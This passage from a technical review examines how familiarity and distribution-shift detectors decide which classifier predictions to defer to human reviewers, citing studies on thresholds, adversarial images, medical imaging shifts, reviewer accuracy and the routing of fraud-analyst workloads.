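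One recommendation is to use separate detectors at several depths, which together recognised a wider range of changes. But each detector adds false alarms. If a hospital uses four detectors and defers a case when any of them flags it, a 5% false alarm rate for each could mean up to 20% overall. Setting each at 1.25% keeps the total within 5%, but makes every detector less sensitive.

### Thresholds chosen before the shift arrives

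Even a good score needs a threshold, and researchers often test scores as if one were easy to find. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 combinations of data, network and detector against nine threats of the kinds that Guérin and colleagues used: new classes, degraded images and deliberately altered images. The detectors had to reject the classifier's errors. For each threat, Dang and colleagues chose thresholds using four sets of examples.

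Thresholds worked best when they were set using familiar cases plus examples of the coming threat. Adding the other eight threats to that set made the results worse. A varied collection of threats spreads the scores widely, because some strange images are classified correctly and some ordinary-looking ones are misclassified. The best threshold for the mixture therefore doesn't suit any particular threat. If an operator does not know which threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend using only familiar cases. The right threshold then depends on the measure it is meant to optimise.

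They first used the F1 score. In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a threshold that rejected every image. The reason is simple arithmetic. If half the predictions are wrong, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. A more selective detector with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.7 scores only 0.65. The geometric mean avoids this trap:

$$
g=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}
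$$

Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the detector accepts, so rejecting everything gives $g=0$. With familiar cases alone, thresholds chosen this way also beat the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, on both $g$ and F1, but they require calibration cases with known answers. Dang and colleagues compare the approaches mainly by rank, so an operator cannot learn from their results how many errors would get through after a poor guess about the threat.

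### Inputs altered to look familiar

Someone with something to gain, such as a fraudster, may deliberately alter an input. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors on images altered to make the classifier wrong. Most of the alterations were too small for a person to notice easily. Under one common attack on an ImageNet network, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.04, so the altered images nearly always scored as more familiar than the originals. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.56, little better than guessing.

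The Mahalanobis distance detected that attack almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.49 under another attack on the same network. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that only two detectors, both Mahalanobis-based, offered even partial protection. None of the attacks was designed to fool the detector, so an attacker who targeted it could probably evade it more often.

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) attacked the familiarity score itself in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. They used a network trained on 20 classes of small photographs. The score, the network's largest raw class value, separated images of those classes from images of 180 new classes with an AUROC of 0.83. When they altered only the new images to look familiar, AUROC fell to 0.12 with a one-step method and 0.01 with an iterative one. When they altered only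 the familiar images to look unfamiliar, the same methods lowered it to 0.34 and 0.06. In a deferral system, this second kind of attack could send reviewers a large number of ordinary cases.

Making all the images look more familiar changed AUROC much less, because most scores rose together. That small change would be misleading for a deferral system. Strong enough alterations lifted the median score of the new images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so a fixed threshold would let most of them through without review. The experiments cover one data set and one network, and the attackers had full access to the network's parameters.

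The main defence is to train on altered examples. Lorenz and colleagues report that training with altered familiar images does not reliably protect against altered foreign ones, so several methods also include foreign images in training. One newer method, which trains a separate network to tell familiar images from foreign ones, performed considerably better than these, but it is resource-intensive. The evidence for such methods comes mostly from small images like those in CIFAR-10. Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing any defence on larger images and against attackers who adapt to it, because attackers have repeatedly bypassed earlier defences. Keeping the network's parameters secret makes attacks easier to detect, but alterations developed on one network often work on another.

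## Whether unfamiliar cases are the ones the classifier gets wrong

A familiarity score is useful for deferral only if the classifier makes more mistakes on the cases the score ranks as unfamiliar. The score should also flag mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, because the classifier already outputs a confidence with every prediction. Researchers can test both points by counting errors on labeled data that differs from the training data.

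### Confidence under shift

The case for a separate score starts from evidence that confidence becomes unreliable under shift. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared classifiers with an ideal system that defers every wrong prediction before any right one. If a classifier's overall accuracy is $a$ and it keeps a share $c$ of the cases, the ideal accuracy on the kept cases is

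$$
\min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{c}\right)
$$

A classifier that is right on 80% of all cases and defers 10% of them could reach 88.9% accuracy on the rest if every deferred case were one it would have gotten wrong. If it reaches only 84%, it falls 4.9 percentage points short of that maximum.

Rabanser and Papernot measured this gap on CIFAR-10 photographs with increasing levels of corruption and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer in which the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The gap grew as the shifts became stronger, because the classifiers were confidently wrong about more cases. Recalibrating the probabilities doesn't help if it preserves their order, since the same cases then go to review. Rabanser and Papernot recommend adding a safeguard such as shift detection, but leave rejecting out-of-distribution inputs to future work.

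Jaeger and colleagues report that on Camelyon17, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for a convolutional network's softmax confidence rose from 0.010 on familiar hospitals to 0.143 on a new one. Part of this increase reflects the network's higher error rate at the new hospital.

Confidence can become a less useful guide to which cases to defer as image quality worsens. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of 16 fixed image encoders, using four collections of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Under cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth. Deferring the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy less as severity rose. The gain approached zero on average and was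 slightly negative for a few encoders.

Some of that decline is unavoidable. Even if every deferred case is an error, deferring 10% of cases raises accuracy on the rest from $a$ to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. This maximum gain is 9.3 points when the initial accuracy is 84% but only 1.7 points when it is 15%.

Lehmann and colleagues also report the excess AURC, the amount by which the AURC exceeds that of a perfect ranking. It was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. A random ranking would have an excess of $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is the average accuracy, or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 in the three cases. The ranking by confidence was therefore about 25% of the way from perfect to random on clean images, 50% at the third level and 70% at the fifth. Confidence still carried some information about errors on the cloudy images, but much less than on clean ones.

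A distance score might detect some of these errors. Lehmann and colleagues had clean and corrupted versions of each image, so they could measure how far corruption moved its features. For an average of 9.9% of test images, the features moved more than the median distance and the classifier assigned a wrong label with confidence above 0.9. The share was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

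The satellite and aerial encoders made the most confident errors, but the overall arrangement of their features changed less under corruption than that of the other encoders, although they lost just as much information about the correct class. A distance score might therefore be least sensitive in these encoders. Lehmann and colleagues suggest trying Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances but did not test them. A deployed detector would also have no clean version of each image for comparison.

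### When more deferral makes the remaining predictions worse

In medical imaging, deferring the cases a classifier is least confident about can leave it with a set on which it performs worse. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained a network on retinal photographs from the United States to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, and tested it on photographs from India. The network's AUROC for telling diseased from healthy eyes was 0.91 on the remaining cases when they deferred the least certain half, but fell to 0.82 when they deferred 70%. Accuracy showed a similar but milder problem. On American test images, deferral improved both measures.

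The network classified some healthy eyes of Indian patients as diseased with more confidence than it had in any of its correct "healthy" predictions. As the confidence threshold rose, the system deferred many correct predictions to human review but not these errors.

Srivastava and colleagues found two remedies. The first, split referral, defers the same share of "healthy" and "diseased" predictions. If the network calls 600 eyes diseased and 400 healthy, a clinic that defers half of all cases would defer the least certain 300 "diseased" predictions and the least certain 200 "healthy" ones. This raised the average AUROC across deferral rates from 0.868 to 0.964. The second remedy trains the network with unlabelled Indian images and penalises features that reveal which country an image comes from. It raised the average to 0.979. On chest X-rays from a new source, split referral raised the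 average from 0.836 to 0.880, and the second remedy raised it to 0.882.

Neither remedy uses a familiarity score. Another training method, which also used unlabelled images from both countries, produced features that separated the countries more clearly than they separated healthy from diseased eyes. The average AUROC with those features was only 0.827. A familiarity score based on them would probably flag most of the Indian images, but the clinic still would not know which diagnoses were wrong.

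### A benchmark that softmax confidence won

Where a classifier's confidence predicts its errors poorly, a familiarity score may predict them even less well. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on six image collections, with shifts ranging from corrupted images to entirely new classes. None of the published methods they tested beat softmax confidence across the whole range. The table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, both using a vision transformer. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

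| Training images | Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | Same hospitals | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | New hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unseen subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Wild animals | Classes left out of training | 267 | 360 |
| House numbers | Digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
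| CIFAR-100 | Varied photographs of new classes | 255 | 222 |

Softmax confidence became much worse at the new hospital, but the Mahalanobis distance was even worse. The Mahalanobis distance also did worse than softmax confidence on all six familiar test sets and on all six tests in which the images changed but the classes did not. It did better on most of the tests with new classes. For those tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the network's errors on familiar images, so the scores only had to separate new classes from correct predictions.

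Performance on familiar data was a poor guide to which version of softmax to use. Averaging softmax over 50 random variations of the transformer scored best on familiar tissue, at 0.05, but scored 304 at the new hospital. Numerical precision also affected results, because computers often store a network's outputs as 32-bit numbers, which can round many high softmax values to exactly one and erase their order. On CIFAR-10, this rounding lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions from 0.949 to 0.859. Earlier comparisons may therefore have made softmax confidence look worse than it is.

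Traub and colleagues later proposed a corrected metric that changed the rankings on most of these collections, but their analysis does not settle whether softmax confidence still performs best overall. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the few confident errors that decided the result under the old metric were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) argues that the best score varies predictably with the geometry of a network's features and the severity of the shift. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting errors. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no score was best throughout. In Heng and Soh's results, however,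 distances that took account of past mistakes did better than softmax confidence on shifted photographs. The evidence is therefore against replacing confidence with plain distance, but combining the two may still help.

### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shift

Monitors that compare whole batches can also flag unfamiliar data when the classifier is making no more errors than before. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a shift in the data. A shift is detectable if a statistical test can tell the new data from the old, task-relevant if it affects what the classifier uses to produce its outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

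Researchers tested two published networks for reading chest X-rays on X-rays from another source. They altered the images in ten ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur, at three levels each. Two monitors each compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones. One used a 64-number summary of the network's features, and the other used the network's five raw outputs, one per medical finding. On unaltered images, both monitors raised alarms in only 3% to 7% of tests.

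Badea and colleagues also changed the features directly, in a way that could not affect the diagnosis. The final layer computes its outputs from the features $h$ as $Wh+b$. For any change $\delta$ with $W\delta=0$,

$$
W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b
$$

A network with two features and weights $(1,0)$, for example, gives the same output for $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$, though the points are far apart. The X-ray networks have 1,024 features, and 1,013 independent directions leave all their outputs unchanged. For comparison, Badea and colleagues deliberately made changes that shifted the five outputs. They later repeated the experiments with two other networks.

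| Change | Networks | Feature monitor's alarms | Output monitor's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Original two | 97% | 52% |
| Altered images | Other two | 95% | 60% |
| Features changed, outputs unchanged | Original two | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Features changed, outputs unchanged | Other two | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Outputs deliberately shifted | Original two | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Outputs deliberately shifted | Other two | 0 of 6 | All 4 of the larger shifts |

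The feature monitor always raised an alarm for harmless feature changes. In the second pair of networks, it missed every deliberate change to the outputs, including larger ones that made the predictions worse. A further test confirmed that it could also miss changes to features outside its 64-number summary. The output monitor raised no alarm for the harmless feature changes, but it missed about half of the altered-image conditions in the original networks.

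Whether an alarm predicted harm depended on the measure of harm. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Badea and colleagues tried to predict how much the score would worsen for a network and type of alteration they had left out. Their error was 0.0068 when they used the average change in the predicted probabilities and 0.0148 when they guessed the average harm seen so far. Predictions based on the feature monitor's measures were no more accurate than that guess.

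The order reversed for losses in AUROC. Predicting the loss from a distance between feature distributions reduced the error by 43% compared with guessing the average, while predicting it from the change in probabilities increased the error by 63%. Hospitals that mainly need to rank patients by urgency might therefore want a different monitor than hospitals that use the probabilities themselves.

The alterations were artificial. The two original networks also had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. The other two networks exceeded that minimum and gave the same result for alterations that left the outputs unchanged, so poor network performance is unlikely to explain that result.

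### Familiar patients in an unfamiliar mix

Errors can also be more common in a set of cases that all look familiar. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied this using 130,486 retinal images from multiple hospitals. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy and measured its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it identified. Sensitivity was 66% overall but ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups. The lowest figure is uncertain because it comes from a group with only 261 test images.

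For White patients, sensitivity was 54%. If a clinic treated mostly White patients, the network would probably miss about 46% of the patients who needed referral, compared with 34% in the original mix. Each image would still resemble images from the training set, so there would be no reason for a detector that scores images one at a time to defer more of them.

Koch and colleagues tested batches instead. Their most successful method trains a second network to tell reference images from new ones, then checks whether it can do so on images it has not seen. If it does better than chance, the two batches differ. With 1,000 training images from each group, the detection rates were:

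| Change in the mix | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| More images of lower quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| A different proportion of men and women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

With 30,000 training images, the detection rate for the change in the mix of sexes reached 79%. Changes towards rarer ethnic groups were easier to detect than a change towards Latin American patients, who made up most of the original data. Detection therefore depended partly on how unusual the new mix was and partly on how visible the difference was in the images.

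Again, how detectable a shift was did not reliably indicate how harmful it was. Among patients with other eye diseases, the network's accuracy over the five grades of retinopathy was lower (84% against 87%), but its sensitivity was higher (82% against 58%). A batch test would flag this shift in the same way whether the clinic cared about accuracy or sensitivity. Sensitivity was 66% for both men and women, so failing to detect the shift in sex would probably have done little harm in this screening task.

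Both studies support using batch monitoring to decide when to collect labels and measure errors. Badea and colleagues show that a batch can look unfamiliar for reasons that don't matter to the classifier. Koch and colleagues show that changes that do matter may not be visible in any single case.

### Why concept shift is invisible

Collecting more inputs can't reveal a change in the labelling rule alone. A familiarity score $s(x)$ is a fixed function of the input. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, then for every threshold $\gamma$,

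$$
P_{\text{new}}\bigl(s(X)<\gamma\bigr)=P_{\text{old}}\bigl(s(X)<\gamma\bigr)
$$

The system defers the same share of cases as before. A batch test with a 5% false alarm rate also keeps raising alarms 5% of the time, however large the batch. Softmax confidence and the classifier's raw outputs are functions of the input too, so monitoring them doesn't help. The error rate, however, changes by

$$
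\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}
=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P_{\text{old}}(h(X)\mid X)-P_{\text{new}}(h(X)\mid X)\bigr]
$$

Here $P(h(X)\mid X)$ is the chance that the classifier's prediction $h(X)$ is correct for a given input. Errors rise if that chance falls, even if the inputs have not changed.

Suppose a bank checks 10,000 card payments a month. Its classifier accepts payments that look ordinary and flags those that look suspicious, such as large purchases from a new device at night. Fraudsters then learn to copy ordinary customers. Meanwhile, more honest customers start shopping at night on new phones, so the number of suspicious-looking payments stays the same.

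| Appearance of payment | Payments per month | Fraudulent before | Fraudulent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,700 | 10 | 210 |
| Suspicious | 300 | 240 | 40 |

Before the change, the classifier missed 10 frauds and wrongly flagged 60 honest payments, an error rate of 0.7%. Afterwards, it missed 210 frauds and wrongly flagged 260 honest payments, an error rate of 4.7%. There were still 250 frauds in total, and the distribution of familiarity scores was identical.

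In practice, the two movements would rarely cancel out exactly. If honest customers kept their old habits, suspicious-looking payments would fall from 300 to 100, and a batch monitor might detect the drop. But each copied payment would still look like thousands of genuine ones, so a detector that scores payments individually would let it through. Fraudsters could make these copies without knowing how the detector works, as long as they knew how ordinary customers behave.

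The bank could detect the change by investigating and labeling a random sample of ordinary-looking payments. With 500 payments a month, it would expect to find about one fraud every two months before the change and about 11 a month afterwards. The sample would have to include payments that both the classifier and the familiarity detector had passed.

### When unfamiliarity tracked error

When the labelling rule stays fixed, a simple equation explains why some detectable shifts do harm and others don't. Suppose each input has one correct label, and let $M$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If $P$ is the old distribution of inputs and $Q$ the new one, then

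$$
\mathrm{err}_Q-\mathrm{err}_P=Q(M)-P(M)
$$

The error rate depends only on the share of cases in $M$, the group the classifier gets wrong. Moving 40% of cases from one group that the classifier gets right to another doesn't change the error rate, but a smaller shift that moves 5% of cases into $M$ raises it by five points.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, use this reasoning to explain why no monitor based on features can track harm exactly. They tested monitors on 14 shifts in tables, images and text, using models that learn a new task from a table of examples without retraining. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which was true of seven. Each monitor examined batches of 128 cases, with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. Averaging their results over the seven shifts in each group gives:

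| Score | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 86% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 55% |

Nearest-neighbour distance flagged benign shifts about as often as harmful ones. It flagged every batch in five of the seven benign shifts, including one in credit-default data where accuracy fell by 2.8 points and one in income data where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. But it flagged only 10% of batches from a newer version of CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points.

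Like Detectron, Nguyen and colleagues' monitor trains for disagreement on new cases, but it briefly retrains only part of the model. On the better of two models, it flagged 95% of harmful batches and 43% of benign ones. They chose one of its settings using data from the known shifts, which a new deployment would not have, but they report that a fixed setting gave similar detection on average. Their method does not cover concept shift, which changes the set $M$ without changing any inputs.

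Across these studies, unfamiliarity was most useful for finding errors when inputs belonged to new classes, because all such inputs lie in $M$. Even then, a distance score helped only if the network's features separated the new classes from the known ones. Under covariate shift, distance could show that a batch had a problem without identifying the errors in it. On tissue from a new hospital, for example, nearest-neighbour distance flagged 95% of Nguyen and colleagues' batches, but in Jaeger and colleagues' tests the Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax confidence at ranking individual errors.

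Unfamiliarity predicted errors poorly when images changed in ways that did not affect the classifier's output, or when familiar kinds of patients arrived in different proportions. It gave no information about errors when only the labelling rule changed. An operator with labelled cases from a past shift can check whether a familiarity score helps find errors by comparing the error rates of familiar and unfamiliar cases that have the same confidence. If the rates are the same, the score adds nothing to confidence under that kind of shift.

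## Whether reviewers decide the deferred cases better

A dermatologist who is right about 90% of ordinary moles may be right about far fewer of the ones a detector sends her, because blur or a rare disease can mislead both her and the classifier. Whether deferral helps depends on how her errors on the deferred cases compare with the classifier's, which can't be determined from her average accuracy.

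### People on unfamiliar cases

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared online workers with simple classifiers on three tasks. Two tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The third was to identify which of five professions a biography described. The classifiers learned only from defendants above a cutoff age of about 25 and from longer biographies, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were unfamiliar. The table gives accuracy for the workers and the classifiers working alone.

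| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: classifier | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People also did worse on the younger defendants, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers' accuracy fell further than people's in all three tasks, but people were more accurate than the classifier in only one, by 0.9 points. If a team had to review 100 biographies, choosing short, unfamiliar ones would add about 8 errors and choosing long ones about 21, so the team would make fewer errors by reviewing none.

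Trained judges or recruiters might do better than online workers. But Liu and colleagues chose the cutoffs to make the classifiers' decline as large as possible, which favours the humans in the comparison.

Other workers saw the classifier's prediction before deciding, but they did not significantly outperform the classifier on unfamiliar cases in any task. When judging defendants, they accepted fewer of its wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, but this was not true for biographies. *Warnings and Endorsements* suggests that such results may occur because people correct AI predictions by similar amounts on ordinary and unusual cases, although unusual ones need larger corrections.

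### What to tell the reviewer

The way a system presents a deferred case can change the reviewer's accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred because its scores were uncertain. The model's prediction was right for half of them. Twenty photographs came with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

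People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because the notice marked the photograph as difficult. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

Even without seeing the model's prediction, people tended to fail on the same photographs as the model. They were right on 66.3% of the photographs it classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. On a broader set of photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time. Those were different people, but the contrast shows that a reviewer's general accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases.

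### Clinicians after a deferral

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral from past decisions that clinicians made without AI. This assumes that clinicians who are told the AI has deferred will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

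Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a prediction for every disease, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the hidden set. The results below cover only the predictions in that set.

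| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's unreliable predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the unreliable predictions. Compared with no AI, deferral led to a statistically significant increase in missed treatments but no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

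Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it was not. The predictions still displayed may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. A hospital could hide all three predictions whenever one is deferred, but the study did not test this.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 among those who had. Experience may help, though the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. All the clinicians saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the change from that baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, because the study assigned clinicians to them at random.

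The deferral notice improved accuracy in the Serengeti study, where reviewers answered a single question about each photograph, but clinicians who saw a deferral notice missed more treatments than they had without AI. A hospital therefore needs to measure its reviewers' errors on cases the system has deferred, using the wording it plans for the notice. Neither study selected cases by familiarity, so neither shows how experts respond to a warning that a case is unusual. The health-app study displayed familiarity to users, but it measured their trust, not their accuracy.

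### When flagged cases exceed capacity

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose a team can review 800 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each day. A detector that flags 5% of cases sends the team 500 a day. If a new scanner raises the share to 40%, the detector flags 4,000 cases a day, and 3,200 of them wait or go unreviewed. If they all wait, the backlog reaches 16,000 cases after five days. Even if flagging then returned to 5%, the team could review only 300 of the waiting cases a day, so clearing the backlog would take about 53 days.

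The operator could make the detector less sensitive by lowering the familiarity threshold $\gamma$ until only 800 cases a day go to review. The classifier would then decide the other 3,200. If it errs on 20% of them, it will make 640 errors a day. The review rate would also settle at 8%, which looks almost normal, so staff might not notice that the data had changed.

Ranking the flagged cases by how likely the classifier is to be wrong lets the same 800 reviews prevent more errors. Suppose the classifier errs on half of 1,000 hard cases and on 10% of the other 3,000 flagged cases, while reviewers err on 10% of both groups. Reviewing 800 flagged cases at random prevents 80 errors, while reviewing 800 of the hard cases prevents 320. But ranking requires a score that can identify the hard cases, and familiarity often did this less well than softmax confidence under covariate shift.

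The operator could also stop using the classifier, for all cases or only for the flagged ones. Cases that reviewers can't take must then wait or follow another procedure, such as the one the clinic used before it had a classifier. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and the older procedure has an average loss of 0.15 per case, including its own errors. The clinic should then use the older procedure for a group of cases on which the classifier errs 20% of the time. It can keep using the classifier for familiar cases if the error rate on those is still 4%.

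All three choices depend on how often the classifier is wrong on flagged cases, which the team can't determine from the flags alone. The team could estimate this error rate by using 100 of its 800 daily reviews on a random sample of flagged cases. If the true rate is 20%, the estimate will usually fall between 12% and 28%, provided the reviewers' answers are reliable enough to serve as correct labels.

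### Dividing alerts among fraud analysts

The 800 reviews would normally be split among people with different skills and working hours. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues studied how to divide suspicious bank-account applications among nine analysts and a classifier. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

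The data set has one million artificial applications modelled on real ones, and 1.1% are fraudulent. A first model, trained on three months of data, flags suspicious applications, and the analysts and a second classifier decide only those. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant counts as 5.7% as bad as accepting a fraudster.

No large public data set records several analysts' decisions, so Alves and colleagues simulated them. A simulated analyst starts from the correct answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application:

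$$
P(\text{reject}\mid\text{honest})=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha t),\qquad
P(\text{accept}\mid\text{fraud})=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha t)
$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $t$ is a weighted sum of the application's features and the first model's score. Each analyst has different weights, so analysts err on different applications. $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the basic error rates, and $\alpha$ controls how much errors depend on the application. With $\beta_0=\beta_1=-1$ and $\alpha=2$, an analyst reviewing an application with $t=0.5$ rejects it 12% of the time if it is honest and accepts it 50% of the time if it is fraudulent. At $t=-0.5$, the two rates swap.

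The system learns from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, with only one analyst's decision on each application. A single model of the whole team estimates $\hat p_{ij}$, the chance that decision-maker $j$ is right about alert $i$. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once:

$$
\max_A\sum_{i,j}\hat p_{ij}A_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j A_{ij}=1,\qquad \sum_i A_{ij}=H_j
$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if analyst $j$ receives alert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $H_j$ is the number of alerts that analyst $j$ can handle in the batch. Suppose two analysts can take one alert each. Ana has a 90% chance of being right about the first alert and 85% about the second, while Ben's chances are 80% and 50%. Giving the first alert to Ana, who is better at it, leaves the second to Ben and yields 1.40 correct decisions on average. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana yields 1.65.

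The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts in the main setting, where accepting one fraudulent application counts as a cost of 1. The first model flags 5% of honest applicants in one column and 15% in the other.

| Who decides the alerts | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank rejects them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
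| Earlier method: best analyst with capacity left | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Whole batch assigned together | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across six combinations of alert rates and costs, the new method reduced costs by an average of 8.4%. It beat the earlier method in five and did no better than random assignment in one. Each analyst took about a tenth of the alerts, as did the classifier, so people decided about 90% of them. A team that can review only 800 of its 4,000 flagged cases would have much less room to choose.

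Alves and colleagues warn that a deferral system may give the hardest cases to the best analysts and so damage their performance ratings. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some random cases. This would make comparisons fairer and supply new data in case analysts' behaviour changes.

### Fraud alerts after a shift

Estimates of analysts' accuracy can fail when applications change. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a thesis at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, added density scores to this kind of system, using the same bank data and the same method of simulating analysts.

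The first of Pearson's two methods weakens the system's estimates as density falls. Let $p$ be a density score between 0 and 1, $g$ the classifier's log-odds for its prediction, $g_j$ the estimated log-odds that analyst $j$ is right, and $a_j$ the analyst's past accuracy. The adjusted log-odds are

$$
\text{classifier: } p\,g,\qquad
\text{analyst: } p\,g_j+(1-p)\log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}
$$

Suppose the system estimates that the classifier and an analyst each have a 95% chance of being right about an application, and the analyst's past accuracy is 80%. If $p=0.1$, the classifier's chance falls to 57% and the analyst's to 82%, so the analyst becomes the better choice. The formula assumes that on strange applications an analyst is about as accurate as her past average, while the classifier does little better than guessing.

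The second method is a gate, like that of Gao and colleagues. If an application's density is too low for both the honest and fraudulent classes, the application goes to the available analyst with the best past accuracy. The learned rule assigns the rest. The gate's threshold adjusts to each batch and to the analysts' capacity.

Pearson tested both methods on alerts from the last month of data, after adding random noise to numbers and randomly switching categories in 20% of the alerts. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts when five analysts could review 40% of them.

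| Noise | Learned rule alone | Least dense cases to analysts | Density-adjusted rule | Gate plus learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.17 | 5.18 |
| Medium | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.41 | 5.25 |
| High | 5.89 | 5.75 | 5.48 | 4.83 |

Under high noise, the gate cut the cost of the learned rule by 18%. When the noise affected only the numbers, the gate made almost no difference (5.06 against 5.07). The team had twice the capacity needed to review every altered alert, so these gains are weak evidence of how the gate would perform if a shift altered more alerts than the team could review.

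The simulation also builds in much of the analysts' advantage. A simulated analyst starts from the correct answer, so scrambling an application doesn't remove the information the analyst needs, whereas a real analyst would have to judge the scrambled form. Pearson therefore shows how to route unfamiliar cases if people still judge them well, but doesn't show whether people do.

### When the reviewer is a stronger model

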